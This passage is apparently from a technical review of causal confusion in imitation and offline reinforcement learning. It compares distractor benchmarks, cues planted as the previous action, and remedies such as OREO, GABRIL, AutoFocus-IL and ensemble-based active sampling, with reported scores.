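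Ortiz and colleagues also tried training the encoder separately before cloning, by having it predict the action between two frames, predict the next representation or reconstruct the image. They also tried an encoder already trained on other images. None of these beat plain behavioural cloning overall. When they trained a second network to reconstruct the picture from the cloned agent's representation, the background objects and the body's colour were missing. A random background doesn't help to predict the expert's action, so cloning had discarded it. A brake light does help to predict the action, which is why behavioural cloning, the most successful method on this benchmark, is also the standard example of a method that produces causal confusion.

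*RL-ViGen* (2023), by Yuan, Yang and colleagues, covers a wider range of tasks: walking, driving, indoor navigation, and manipulation with a robot arm or a robot hand. Its agents train in one fixed scene and then face new colours, lighting, camera angles, layouts or robot bodies without further training. None of the eight algorithms did best in every test. One with an encoder pretrained on photographs did best at indoor navigation, and one that altered the frequencies in the image did best at driving. All eight did poorly with new layouts and new robot bodies.

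This procedure mostly tests how an agent handles unfamiliar images. A wall that is white in every training frame can't correlate with the reward, so a policy that fails when the wall turns blue was not following a misleading cue. A good score can also be deceptive. The DrQ algorithm generalised somewhat in the driving task, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had collapsed into choosing actions in much the same way whatever the image showed.

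Distractors can also resemble the agent, as in *AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which adds a second body that looks the same but doesn't respond to the agent's actions. The agent then finds it harder to work out which body it controls than it would with a video background. But resembling the agent is different from being correlated with the reward. The usual remedy, ignoring whatever the agent can't control, would also fail in driving, because a driver has to notice pedestrians without controlling them.

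### Image augmentation and bisimulation

Image augmentation trains an agent on altered copies of its observations, on the assumption that the alteration doesn't change the right action. The usual alteration in these benchmarks is a random crop, which shifts everything in the picture by a few pixels. A method called RAD uses one random crop per image. DrQ averages over two when it calculates the target that the agent's value estimate should match:

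y = r + γ · ½[V(crop₁(s′)) + V(crop₂(s′))]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next observation, and V estimates the future return from s′. Averaging makes the target depend less on exactly where things appear in the image.

Stone and colleagues found that cropping raised the average score of SAC, a standard algorithm, from 265 to 836 in clean scenes. The score rose from 98 to 270 with easy dynamic distractors, but only from 86 to 89 with medium ones.

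Bisimulation is a rule for deciding which differences between situations an agent can ignore. It puts two situations in the same group if, for every action, both give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group next. Because each group is defined partly by the groups that can follow it, the rule accounts for all future rewards, not only the next one. It would group two street scenes that differ only in a billboard, but separate two that differ in whether a pedestrian is about to step out, even if the immediate reward is the same.

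Many groupings satisfy this rule, including the useless one that gives every situation its own group. The coarsest grouping discards the most information while keeping everything needed to act well. DBC, which never learned the door task, approximates bisimulation by measuring distances between situations. VIBES, a 2026 method by Freed and colleagues, is designed to find the grouping itself.

VIBES encodes the agent's history of images and actions as a representation zₜ. One network predicts the reward rₜ from zₜ and the action aₜ. A second predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. A third, called the adversary, predicts that next representation from the full history. Training maximises the sum over time of

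log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

where p stands for the first two networks and q for the adversary. If the encoder has thrown away something that helps to predict the next representation, the adversary can still find it in the history and predict better. The difference between the first two terms then lowers the objective, so training pushes the encoder to keep that information. No term asks the network to reconstruct the picture.

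Freed and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't penalise unnecessary information. The pressure to drop a background comes from the limited capacity of the representation, which is 50 numbers with a fixed amount of noise. They prove that the best possible solution is a bisimulation if the representation can hold everything needed for exact prediction and the training data cover all histories and actions. The noise in their encoder rules out exact prediction, so the method can only approach this ideal.

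The researchers tested VIBES at the easy dynamic level of the Distracting Control Suite, with four videos for training and four new ones for evaluation. VIBES averaged a score of 701 after 500,000 steps, about twice the best result Stone and colleagues obtained at this level. The strongest competitor, HRSSM, averaged 599, and DBC averaged 68. VIBES fell to 606 without the adversary, and to 417 when the researchers replaced the adversarial objective with image reconstruction.

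The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm in front of 88 indoor scenes. On both tasks, VIBES did about as well as DreamerV3, a well-known method that reconstructs images, with less than a third as many learned parameters. To check how much background information the representations contained, the researchers found, for each frame, the five frames from other episodes with the most similar representations. On the task of lifting a cube, 8 per cent of these neighbours shared the original frame's background, compared with 41 per cent for DreamerV3. If an encoder ignored the background completely, about 1 per cent would share it. This is good evidence that VIBES discards most of an irrelevant background.

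### Why a method can pass these tests and still be confused

In all of these image tests, the background does not depend on where the reward is, so an objective that keeps whatever predicts reward does not favour keeping the background. A planted cue does predict reward in training, so the same objective favours keeping it.

The lamp that matches the right choice in 98 per cent of frames shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the agent earns 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, and that braking and driving on are right equally often. A representation with no useful content then lacks one bit of information about the reward in each frame. Adding a random background doesn't change that, while adding only the lamp reduces the missing information to 0.14 bits. The reward term in VIBES would therefore strongly favour the lamp over an empty representation, and a network with little capacity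 might keep the lamp rather than a pedestrian detector that needs more capacity.

VIBES's best result, on a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target, illustrates the same property. VIBES scored 930, while the best earlier method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods mainly represent what the agent's actions affect and so neglect the target, whereas VIBES has to keep everything that predicts reward. VIBES therefore keeps the target, which determines the reward, but it would also keep a lamp that only accompanies the reward.

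In principle, the coarsest bisimulation would discard the lamp, because if the pedestrian is visible, two scenes that differ only in the lamp lead to the same rewards and futures. But the definition compares every possible scene, including a lit lamp on an empty road, while a network learns only from the scenes in its data. The proof requires data that cover all histories, and the data can't do so if the lamp always matches the pedestrian's presence. Even with full coverage, the proof guarantees a bisimulation but not the coarsest one. An encoder could keep both the lamp and the pedestrian, and the policy could still choose its actions based on the lamp.

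Cropping doesn't solve the problem either, because shifting the image by a few pixels doesn't change whether a lamp that stays in the picture is on or off. The lamp still matches the right action in 98 per cent of frames. Randomly changing colours could break a colour cue, but it would also make a real traffic light harder to read. The designer has to know which feature is causal to choose an alteration that removes only the cue.

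The formal definitions of a distractor don't rule out misleading cues as firmly as the benchmarks do. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) divide the state into a relevant and an irrelevant part. Like earlier authors, they assume that the reward depends only on the relevant part and the action, and that the irrelevant part doesn't influence how the relevant part changes. A brake light meets both conditions because it changes neither the road nor the reward. Ortiz and colleagues also assume that the irrelevant part evolves only from its own past. This excludes a lamp that responds to the pedal, but the equation for how the state changes would still allow a wall colour chosen at the start of each episode to match the goal's position. The benchmarks exclude such cues by choosing backgrounds at random.

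Kim and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent's model reconstruct only the parts of the image that a mask marks as relevant. This can work well against moving backgrounds. It would also remove a dashboard lamp, but only if the designer had already identified the lamp as a misleading cue and left it out of the mask.

Distractor benchmarks are still useful for studying causal confusion. If an agent can't cope with a random lamp, it has trouble with clutter, and that may also be why it fails with a correlated lamp. The effect of the correlation is clear only when an agent handles the random lamp but fails after training with the correlated one.

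### Are planted cues too artificial?

Failures in these games may reveal little about real systems, since nobody puts a yellow tile in the corner of a real camera image. Gupta and colleagues found no such confusion in most of the 20 Atari games, and chose the racing game Enduro for further study because the cue consistently did harm there. A benchmark chosen this way can show that a failure is possible and compare remedies for it, but it can't show how often the failure occurs in practice. Researchers may also overfit their methods to a popular benchmark, as Yuan and colleagues warn, so a method tuned to ignore corner tiles might not help with a cue such as brake lights.

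The planted cues imitate patterns in real data. Gupta and colleagues cite reports of driving agents that stop at every pedestrian crossing because crossings and pedestrians often appear together. They also cite reports of agents that keep cruising when they can read their current speed. A robot's successive actions resemble each other because its body can't change position abruptly, and showing the previous action on an Atari screen imitates this pattern.

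Distractor benchmarks are no more natural than benchmarks with planted cues. In Ortiz and colleagues' benchmark, a cheetah runs in front of falling synthetic objects, and they list the synthetic distractors among its limitations. The artificial design of both kinds of benchmark gives researchers control. For example, a researcher who plants a tile knows that it has no effect on the right action and can switch it without changing anything else. With natural footage, researchers rarely have that knowledge or the ability to change one cue alone. To find out how common causal confusion is outside these games, they need to intervene in the same way on policies trained on ordinary data, using cues that nobody planted.

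## What happens when the agent's previous action is visible on the screen?

The most widely used planted cue for testing imitation from images is the agent's own previous action, printed on the screen of an Atari game. De Haan and colleagues introduced this test on Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning and cloned its play from two consecutive frames at a time. One policy saw the original frames, while the other saw the same frames with a small number in the corner that stood for the expert's previous action.

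The expert often repeats an action, so the on-screen number showing its previous action is a good predictor of its next one. When the cloned policy plays, the number shows the policy's own previous action, so a policy that only copied the number would repeat its first action forever.

Both policies predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings almost perfectly. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower validation loss (prediction error on recordings kept out of training) but earned less reward in play. With more demonstrations, policies trained on the original input approached the expert's score, while those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. The same happened when the researchers added the previous action to the inputs in two control tasks without images, a car that has to climb a hill and a one-legged hopping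 robot.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who had not deliberately added a cue. The policies drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* using overhead images, with or without a record of the car's recent positions. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Policy's input | Perplexity on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
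|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. This is consistent with causal confusion, because past positions reveal what the car was just doing. But the comparison removes the whole history at once, so it can't show which part caused the worse driving.

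### Why the expert's response to an intervention matters

Behavioural cloning learns how likely the expert was to take each action in recorded frames that look like the current one. These probabilities partly reflect what the expert saw and did one step earlier. In Pong, if the previous action is printed on the screen, an "up" is evidence that the expert was chasing a high ball and will therefore keep moving up. Once the cloned policy is in control, the printed action is the policy's own, so it is no longer evidence of what an expert would do.

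De Haan and colleagues represent this change as an intervention on X. A policy robust to it has to model p(A | do(X)), which is what the expert would do if someone set the screen's contents by hand.

They prove that a learner whose model matches the expert's p(A | do(X)) for every X must have the right causal graph. Intervening on X cuts every arrow that leads into it, including those from Z. The only remaining links between X and A are arrows from the features that the expert responds to, so a feature that now makes no difference to A has no arrow to A. If the model and the expert match under every intervention, they agree on which features make no difference, and therefore on which features have arrows to A. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Without this assumption, two influences could cancel out and hide an arrow.

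Under the proof's strict standard, the learner must match the expert on every possible screen. A policy that encounters only some of those screens could still perform well with the wrong causal graph.

The usual statistical test can fail to identify the causes of the expert's action from recordings alone. It checks whether a feature still carries information about the action once Z is known. In the hill-climbing task, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shared 0.65 bits. Once Z was known, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would rule out both true causes along with the previous action. This happens because the simulator computes the car's new state from its previous state and action, so Z already determines the new state. Many real observations also follow from the past in this way, which is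 why de Haan and colleagues used active intervention instead.

### Searching for the features to hide

Their remedy is to try different lists of causes. This requires separate features, which raw pixels don't provide, so they trained a β-VAE. This network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that encourages each number to capture a different feature. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

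A mask G has one entry for each number, 1 to keep it and 0 to hide it. Thirty numbers allow about a billion masks, too many to train a separate policy for each, so a single network handles all of them. For every training example, the program draws a random mask, and the network predicts the expert's action as f(X ⊙ G, G), where X is now the list of numbers and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The network also receives G as a separate input so it can learn a different rule for each mask.

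The program then searches for the best mask by playing the game. In each episode, it picks a mask, plays with it and records the return. It fits the formula

return ≈ w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + b

to all the results so far, and makes masks with a high predicted return more likely in the next episode. At the end, it keeps the numbers with positive weights.

Suppose three numbers encode the ball, the paddle and the printed action. The policy's return is 20 with the mask that keeps the ball and the paddle but hides the printed action, and 0 with the other seven masks. The average return is 5 over the four masks that keep the ball and 0 over the four that hide it. The averages are the same for the paddle, but for the printed action they are 0 when the mask keeps it and 5 when the mask hides it. The fitted weights are 5, 5 and −5, which identify the right mask even though the return is not a sum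 of separate contributions.

A second version of the search uses an expert's answers instead of the game's reward. The program plays with random masks, selects the situations where the differently masked policies disagree most, and queries the expert about what to do there. It then favors masks whose policies match the expert's answers.

On Pong and UpNDown, searching by playing the game raised the score to that of a policy trained on encodings of the original screen. On Enduro, it also raised the score, but not to that level. The encoding lowered scores somewhat because the policy had to use features the β-VAE had learned for reconstructing images. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games, and the researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, both search by play and expert queries found the true causes.

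To inspect the mask for Pong, the researchers replaced the hidden numbers with random values and decoded the result into a picture. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the printed digit changed or became unreadable, so the search had hidden the right feature.

The method only works if the encoding separates the cue from the causes. In the hill-climbing task, the researchers rotated the three inputs so that each number combined all three features. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they searched by playing the task, and from −140 to −165 when they queried an expert.

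Later researchers had less success with the method. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, tested it on four simulated robots, using lists of joint positions instead of images. After 100 interactions with the environment, it scored below ordinary cloning on all four. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that 100 episodes of play improved the method's score only slightly on six Atari games. The published code covered only the hill-climbing task, so the 2021 team had to rebuild the image version. Policies trained on its encodings at first predicted the expert's actions no better than chance, so the team also trained the encoder to predict actions. Both papers attribute the method's poor results to the difficulty of separating features in complex observations.

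### Is this a causal problem or a covariate shift?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that de Haan and colleagues confuse causality with covariate shift. According to the paper, a learner comes to rely on features that predict actions well but also create strong feedback. The learner's errors are rare overall but concentrated in particular situations, which in the Atari games would be the moments when the expert changes its action. The paper proposes measuring the resulting shift and correcting for it directly.

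Cloning can fail even with unlimited data if an unobserved confounder is present. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the agent chooses a route only once, so no earlier action can affect the observation. Under training conditions, two cloned policies score 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, so the bias is easy to miss. Reweighting the recordings to correct for covariate shift can't remove the bias, because the learned action probabilities are wrong once conditions change.

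The printed action is a different case because it, the ball and the paddles are all visible. More demonstrations or better coverage should help, as the covariate-shift account predicts. DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action in situations the cloned policy reaches, overcame the cue in the hill-climbing and hopping tasks. But it needed hundreds of queries in the first and tens of thousands in the second, far more than the mask search. Even if feedback causes the damage, finding the misleading feature can take much less effort than collecting expert actions for every situation the feature leads to.

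### Dropping whole objects at random

The mask search needs either an expert or trial runs of policies that may be bad, which is a serious drawback for a car. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* introduces OREO, which uses only the recordings.

OREO begins with a VQ-VAE, a network that divides the encoded image into a grid and replaces the contents of each cell with the nearest of 512 learned codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same or similar codes. The researchers then train a policy by behavioural cloning while dropping each code with a 50 per cent chance, which removes all the cells with that code at once. Ordinary dropout removes cells or units individually, so enough of a printed digit may remain for the network to read it.

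Suppose the digit and the ball have one code each. In a quarter of the training updates, the policy sees only the ball and has to learn from it. But in another quarter it sees only the digit, which encourages it to use the digit. At test time it sees both. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that OREO weakens the policy's attention to a nuisance feature without eliminating it.

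The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games, using recordings from the end of another agent's training and showing the policy one frame at a time. The table gives average scores over the games, on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human player is 100 per cent.

| Method | Original screen | Previous action printed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 82.0 | 73.2 |
| Dropout of single units | 91.5 | 79.0 |
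| DropBlock (dropout of square patches) | 99.0 | 91.7 |
| De Haan and colleagues' method, without its search | 85.4 | 71.7 |
| OREO | 114.9 | 105.6 |

OREO had the best average score both with and without the previous action printed on the screen. With the action printed, its median score was 51.2, compared with 44.1 for behavioral cloning. The median improved much less than the average, so large gains in some games account for much of the average improvement.

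In these results, OREO improves the policy on average but does not reduce the damage from the printed action. It beats cloning by 32.4 points with the action printed and by 32.9 without it. Printing the action lowers cloning's average score by 8.8 points and OREO's by 9.3. In Hero, OREO does reduce the damage, losing about 1,200 points where cloning loses about 3,200, but in CrazyClimber it loses about 13,900 where cloning loses about 8,800.

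The researchers attribute the gain on original screens to naturally occurring causal confusion. In Pong, they found that a cloned policy relied on the score display. A policy trained on ordinary frames did poorly whether or not the scores were visible, whereas a policy trained with the scores covered did well in both cases. This is good evidence of a natural misleading cue in Pong, but it doesn't show that such cues explain the gains in the other games, because dropping parts of an image can also reduce ordinary overfitting.

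OREO also improved behavioural cloning in CARLA, a driving simulator, where nobody had added a cue. The share of successful trips rose from 17 to 36 per cent without moving obstacles and from 18 to 30 per cent with them.

### Removing information about the past action

A policy that sees several frames can often infer its previous action from how things have moved, so the copycat problem can arise even when that action isn't displayed on the screen. Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to cases where the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the history. Discarding the history would remove the cue, but a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

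Wen and colleagues train the encoder to remove some of the information about the previous action from its representation. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the representation, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Since the previous and next actions are usually the same, removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of the information about the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action, so that the encoder learns to remove only what the representation adds about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals.

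In the one-minute braking recording, for example, the previous action differs from the next one in only two of the 600 frames. An adversary that knows the next action can already guess the previous one correctly in the other 598. It gains from the representation only by learning when the two actions differ, so this is the information the encoder has to remove. Formally, the encoder E, the policy's output network F and the adversary D optimise

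min over E, F and max over D of: L(F(e), aₜ) + λ·KL − α·L(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

where e is the representation, aₜ is the expert's next action, L is prediction error and KL is a penalty on the amount of information in e.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions from two successive moments, but no speeds. On the hopping robot, the method raised the return from 293 with ordinary cloning to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. On the running half-cheetah, the return rose from 820 to 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336. On the humanoid, it rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963.

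Prediction error was also a misleading guide to performance on the hopping robot. A version of the method without the KL penalty predicted the expert's next action with about ten times the error of ordinary cloning, yet earned more than twice the return. Wen and colleagues also measured copying directly by training a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The error was 0.0086 for the expert, 0.0011 for ordinary cloning and 0.0023 for the full method. The full method's actions were therefore less predictable from earlier ones than ordinary cloning's, but still much more predictable than the expert's.

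With this method, the designer chooses what the adversary predicts, so they must know the misleading feature in advance. Copying the previous action often matters in practice when agents use cameras, but Wen and colleagues write that their improvement in image-based experiments was not yet significant.

### Varying the start of each recording

Pfrommer and colleagues look for misleading features without playing the game or asking an expert about particular situations. They assume the experimenter can choose the starting state of each demonstration, such as the angle of a pole the expert has to balance.

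After the first frame, almost everything in a recording is correlated because it shares a past. The experimenter breaks this link by choosing the starting state at random. The program then runs two statistical checks on each entry of a β-VAE encoding across the recordings. It looks for a state variable that is related both to that entry in the first frame and to one of the expert's actions soon afterwards. If no state variable passes both checks, the program hides the entry. A previous action printed on the screen should fail the first check, because it doesn't depend on the chosen starting state.

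Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings, this procedure almost surely never hides a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the causal graph stays the same over time, the expert reacts within a set number of steps, every feature the expert uses depends on the underlying state, and the probabilities change smoothly. In practice, the encoding must separate the features, and the experimenter must know the starting state.

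They tested the method on images from two simple control tasks. In CartPole, where a moving cart must balance a pole, a square in the corner changed colour with the previous force on the cart. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target, the position of a red dot showed the two previous joint forces. The method did much better than ordinary cloning in both tasks. In CartPole, it did almost as well as covering the cue by hand, but a gap remained in Reacher, probably because the encoding had not separated the features cleanly.

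The guarantee does not cover the features that the procedure keeps, some of which may be misleading. The procedure's rule suggests that a speedometer reading, for example, would stay in the input even if the driver never looks at it. The reading passes both checks because it depends on the car's starting speed, as does the driver's decision to brake. The method therefore suits a cue that records only past actions better than one that also reflects the state of the world.

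### Directing attention with gaze or a vision-language model

People usually look at what matters for their next move, so their eye movements may indicate the causal features. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes in total. For each frame, they drew a soft spot around the point of gaze, and added fainter, wider spots for nearby earlier and later frames. During training, a penalty pushes the encoder's activity towards the marked regions:

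loss = cloning loss + λ · (average squared difference between the activity map and the gaze map)

The finished policy needs no eye tracker. A proof shows that training with gaze data can make a policy robust to misleading features, but only if gaze never depends on those features and the gaze map contains everything the policy needs. The researchers acknowledge that neither condition will hold exactly. For example, when a driver glances at the dashboard, the gaze map marks the brake light as relevant.

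Printing the previous action on the screen lowered ordinary cloning's score in all 15 games, by about 30 per cent on average. GABRIL improved on cloning by an average of 13.0 per cent on the original screens and 27.1 per cent with the number visible. This is better evidence that a method counters the cue than OREO's results are, because GABRIL's advantage grew when the researchers added the number. In the same tests, OREO's advantage fell from 13.0 to 11.3 per cent. The largest improvement with the number visible, 32.7 per cent, came from combining GABRIL with GMD, an earlier method that uses gaze to decide which units to drop.

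In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the printed number still scored below ordinary cloning without it. In Qbert, for example, adding the number cut cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raised it to 5,840.

Eye tracking is inconvenient outside a laboratory. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replace it with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Given frames from a demonstration, the model describes the task and lists objects that may matter. A detector finds these objects in every frame. The model then receives the image and the expert's action, and picks the objects that were important for that action. Training penalises encoder activity elsewhere in the image.

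Gong and colleagues tested this in CARLA with the driver's previous action drawn along the top of the picture. A red circle represented the brake light, an arrow showed the steering, and the arrow's thickness showed the throttle. The table gives driving scores out of 100, each from 20 drives.

| Method and input | Routes seen in training | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning, original images | 47.8 | 12.2 |
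| AutoFocus-IL, original images | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| AutoFocus-IL, previous action drawn | 44.7 | 26.8 |

AutoFocus-IL scored highest in every comparison, including those with methods that used human gaze. But its score on familiar routes was still almost 18 points lower with the drawn symbols.

The researchers also tested AutoFocus-IL on a real robot arm, with objects added to the background in what they call the confounded condition. The robot lifted a carrot in seven of ten attempts with AutoFocus-IL and in one of ten with ordinary cloning. The added objects are closer to distractors than to a printed action because they aren't correlated with the correct movement, so the result is better evidence about clutter than about causal confusion.

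AutoFocus-IL relies on the vision-language model to distinguish causes from their effects. The model rates importance only when the set of visible objects changes, so it can miss a pedestrian who was already in view and then steps into the road. Like a mask, both attention methods can direct a policy to the right object but can't stop it from using that object's movement to infer and copy its own previous action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that GABRIL is not designed to prevent this copying.

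### What each remedy needs

Only the adversarial method requires researchers to specify the cue in advance, but each of the other methods requires something that may be just as hard to obtain.

| Remedy | Who or what identifies the cue? | Further requirements | Where researchers tested it against the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask search, by de Haan and colleagues | Episode returns or an expert's answers | Separated features; play in the environment | Three Atari games and two control tasks |
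| OREO | Nothing identifies it | Objects that receive separate codes | 27 Atari games |
| Adversary, by Wen and colleagues | The designer | Recorded past actions | Six simulated robots, without images |
| Varied starting states, by Pfrommer and colleagues | Statistical checks | Separated features; control and knowledge of the starting state | Images from two control tasks |
| GABRIL | The demonstrator's gaze | An eye tracker during recording | 15 Atari games |
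| AutoFocus-IL | A vision-language model | An object detector that works on the scene | Driving in CARLA |

A company with a large archive of driving footage can't go back to record the drivers' gaze or choose where each journey began, and it may be unwilling to let bad policies drive. It could still apply OREO or AutoFocus-IL to the archive as it stands. It could also use the adversarial method if the archive includes the drivers' actions and the engineers know that copying is the problem.

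### Does a printed digit stand in for cues in real footage?

Printing the agent's previous action on the screen creates the same feedback that makes brake lights a dangerous cue. The driving results with and without history suggest that similar cues do harm even when no one has added them deliberately.

The harm the digit does depends heavily on the recordings. It lowered cloning's score in all 15 games recorded from human players. In the 27-game study, which used recordings of a trained agent, it lowered the score in 18 games, raised it in eight and left it unchanged in one. Enduro and UpNDown, two of the three original games, were among those where the score rose. The difference may arise because people hold a button down for longer, so their last action predicts the next one better, but neither study tested this. In offline reinforcement learning, Gupta and colleagues found the effect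 in only a few of 20 games.

The digit may sometimes carry useful information. The policy in the 27-game study received a single frame, which doesn't show which way the ball or a car is moving. The expert's previous action can hint at that movement, which might explain why printing it sometimes helped.

The largest difference between a printed action digit and the cue in real footage is where the cue appears. The digit occupies its own corner, so it is easier for an encoder to separate, for OREO to drop and for a gaze map to leave out. In video from a moving car, the previous steering action appears as a shift of the whole scene between frames. That shift also helps show how fast the car is turning and how other vehicles are moving, so no region of the image contains the cue alone. A method can therefore do well against a printed digit and still fail to stop a policy from copying its past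 actions in ordinary video.

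## What happens when the cases that expose the misleading cue are rare?

Most remedies for the on-screen action cue change the image or the representation. Gupta and colleagues instead change how often the network trains on each recorded step. They build on earlier work in which engineers reduced causal confusion by giving extra weight to examples that break the correlation. This worked on fixed data sets, so the data already contained the necessary examples and ordinary training had made too little use of them. But the engineers had to know the cue to pick the examples. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the examples could be chosen using the agent's own uncertainty or prediction errors instead.

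### Three data sets with few counterexamples

In Traffic-World, a tile turns yellow whenever the vehicle ahead is blocked. The 7,000 recorded episodes come from an agent trained by online reinforcement learning. In most of them, the traffic light stays green throughout. In some, the agent waits for a red light behind another vehicle, so the yellow tile and the light both indicate that it should stop. The light turns red with the agent at the front of the queue in only a couple of episodes, and the agent must then stop even though the tile is grey. An agent can therefore do well on nearly all the data without learning what the light means.

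In the Maze data, the goal is at a random location in only 200 of the 6,200 episodes and in the top right corner in the rest. In Enduro, the agent earns reward by overtaking cars, and the screen shows its previous action. Showing the previous action did no harm in most of the 20 Atari games, so the Enduro results only show what active sampling can do in a game where the cue does harm. They don't measure how much it would help in a typical game.

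### Conservative Q-learning

All the agents learned by conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. A Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning moves this estimate towards

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward and s′ is the next situation. The maximum causes trouble offline. If the network overrates an action that nobody took in the recordings, the maximum picks out that action and passes the error back to earlier steps. An online agent would try the action and find out, but an offline agent can't.

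CQL adds a penalty that holds down the values of unrecorded actions. For a recorded action a, its loss is

½(Q(s, a) − y)² + α · [log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With two actions that both have a value of 2, the bracket equals 0.69. If the value of the unrecorded action falls to 0, the bracket shrinks to 0.13.

The bracket is also the behavioural cloning loss for a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q, so CQL is partly an imitation method. Although the agent also learns from rewards, it can lower this penalty by relying on a yellow tile that predicts the recorded action, just as it could lower a cloning loss. Gupta and colleagues chose CQL because methods of this kind work well on narrow, biased data, which is also the most likely to produce causal confusion.

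### How an ensemble finds the useful examples

Active sampling scores every recorded step and trains more often on steps with high scores. Gupta and colleagues compute the score from an ensemble, a set of Q-networks trained side by side on the same steps. The networks should agree on common steps because they have trained on many of them, but they are more likely to disagree on a rare step, such as a yellow tile with a clear road ahead, where the data constrain their outputs much less.

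They measure disagreement about advantages rather than about Q-values. An action's advantage is its value compared with the average value in that situation:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ_b pᵢ(b | s) · Qᵢ(s, b)

The subscript i indexes the networks, and pᵢ(b | s) is exp Qᵢ(s, b) divided by the sum of exp Qᵢ(s, ·) over all actions. Each step's score is the variance of Aᵢ(s, a) across the ensemble, and the probability of drawing a step is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

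The method uses advantages because each network learns from its own estimates of later values, so its Q-values can all drift up or down together. Suppose one network gives braking and driving on the values 5 and 3, and another gives them 9 and 7. Both networks rate braking two points higher, so the advantage of braking is 0.24 in both and the variance is zero. If the second network instead gave 7 and 9, its advantage for braking would be −1.76 and the variance would be 1. The networks would then disagree about which action is better, which is what the method is meant to detect. Gupta and colleagues also note that an advantage resembles a treatment effect in medicine, because it estimates how much the choice of action changes the outcome.

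One version of the method scores the recorded action, and another scores the action the ensemble currently prefers. A third scores each step by its temporal-difference error, the gap between Q(s, a) and the target y. Prioritised experience replay, an established technique in online reinforcement learning, uses the same rule.

Even a moderate difference in scores can change the training data a lot. If 2 per cent of steps contradict the tile and their scores are ten times as high as the rest, those steps make up 17 per cent of the sampled steps. A batch of 512, the size used in Traffic-World, would then contain about 87 of them instead of 10.

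Untrained networks disagree more or less arbitrarily, so the researchers trained on uniformly sampled data for one pass before they began scoring. In Traffic-World, the steps where the tile was yellow but the recorded agent rightly moved forward then scored in the 98th percentile. The ensemble had identified an important group of counterexamples without being given any information about the tile.

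### What active sampling achieved

In Traffic-World, active sampling removed the fourfold slowdown that the tile caused under uniform sampling. Actively trained agents that saw the tile performed about as well as uniformly trained agents that didn't. The variance-based versions found a good policy quickly. Sampling by temporal-difference error was less reliable because some runs succeeded very early but others did not reach the maximum reward.

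In Maze, active sampling matched the best reward of uniform sampling in half as many steps. The final rewards on randomly placed goals were similar, so the benefit was mostly speed. When the goal was in its usual corner, both kinds of agent did about equally well throughout. This is good evidence that active sampling corrected the agent's mistake about the goal rather than just teaching it to navigate better.

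In Enduro, active sampling also raised the final reward, by about 40 per cent. The researchers then repeated the training on random subsets of the recordings.

| Recordings used | Uniform | Variance, recorded action | Variance, preferred action | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 660 | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |
| 70 per cent | 570 | 850 | 810 | 820 |
| A smaller share | 470 | 780 | 560 | 560 |

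All three active methods did better with 70 per cent of the data than uniform sampling did with all of it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that collecting more data with the same skew is unlikely to fix causal confusion. The table only partly supports this, because the reward from uniform sampling was still rising as the data grew.

The Enduro result is also weaker evidence about causal confusion than the Maze result. Every actively trained agent in the comparison saw the printed action, so some of the gain could come from choosing better training steps, which would also help on a screen without the printed action. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate, batch size and α for uniform sampling and gave every method the same number of networks, so the comparison did not favour active sampling in those respects.

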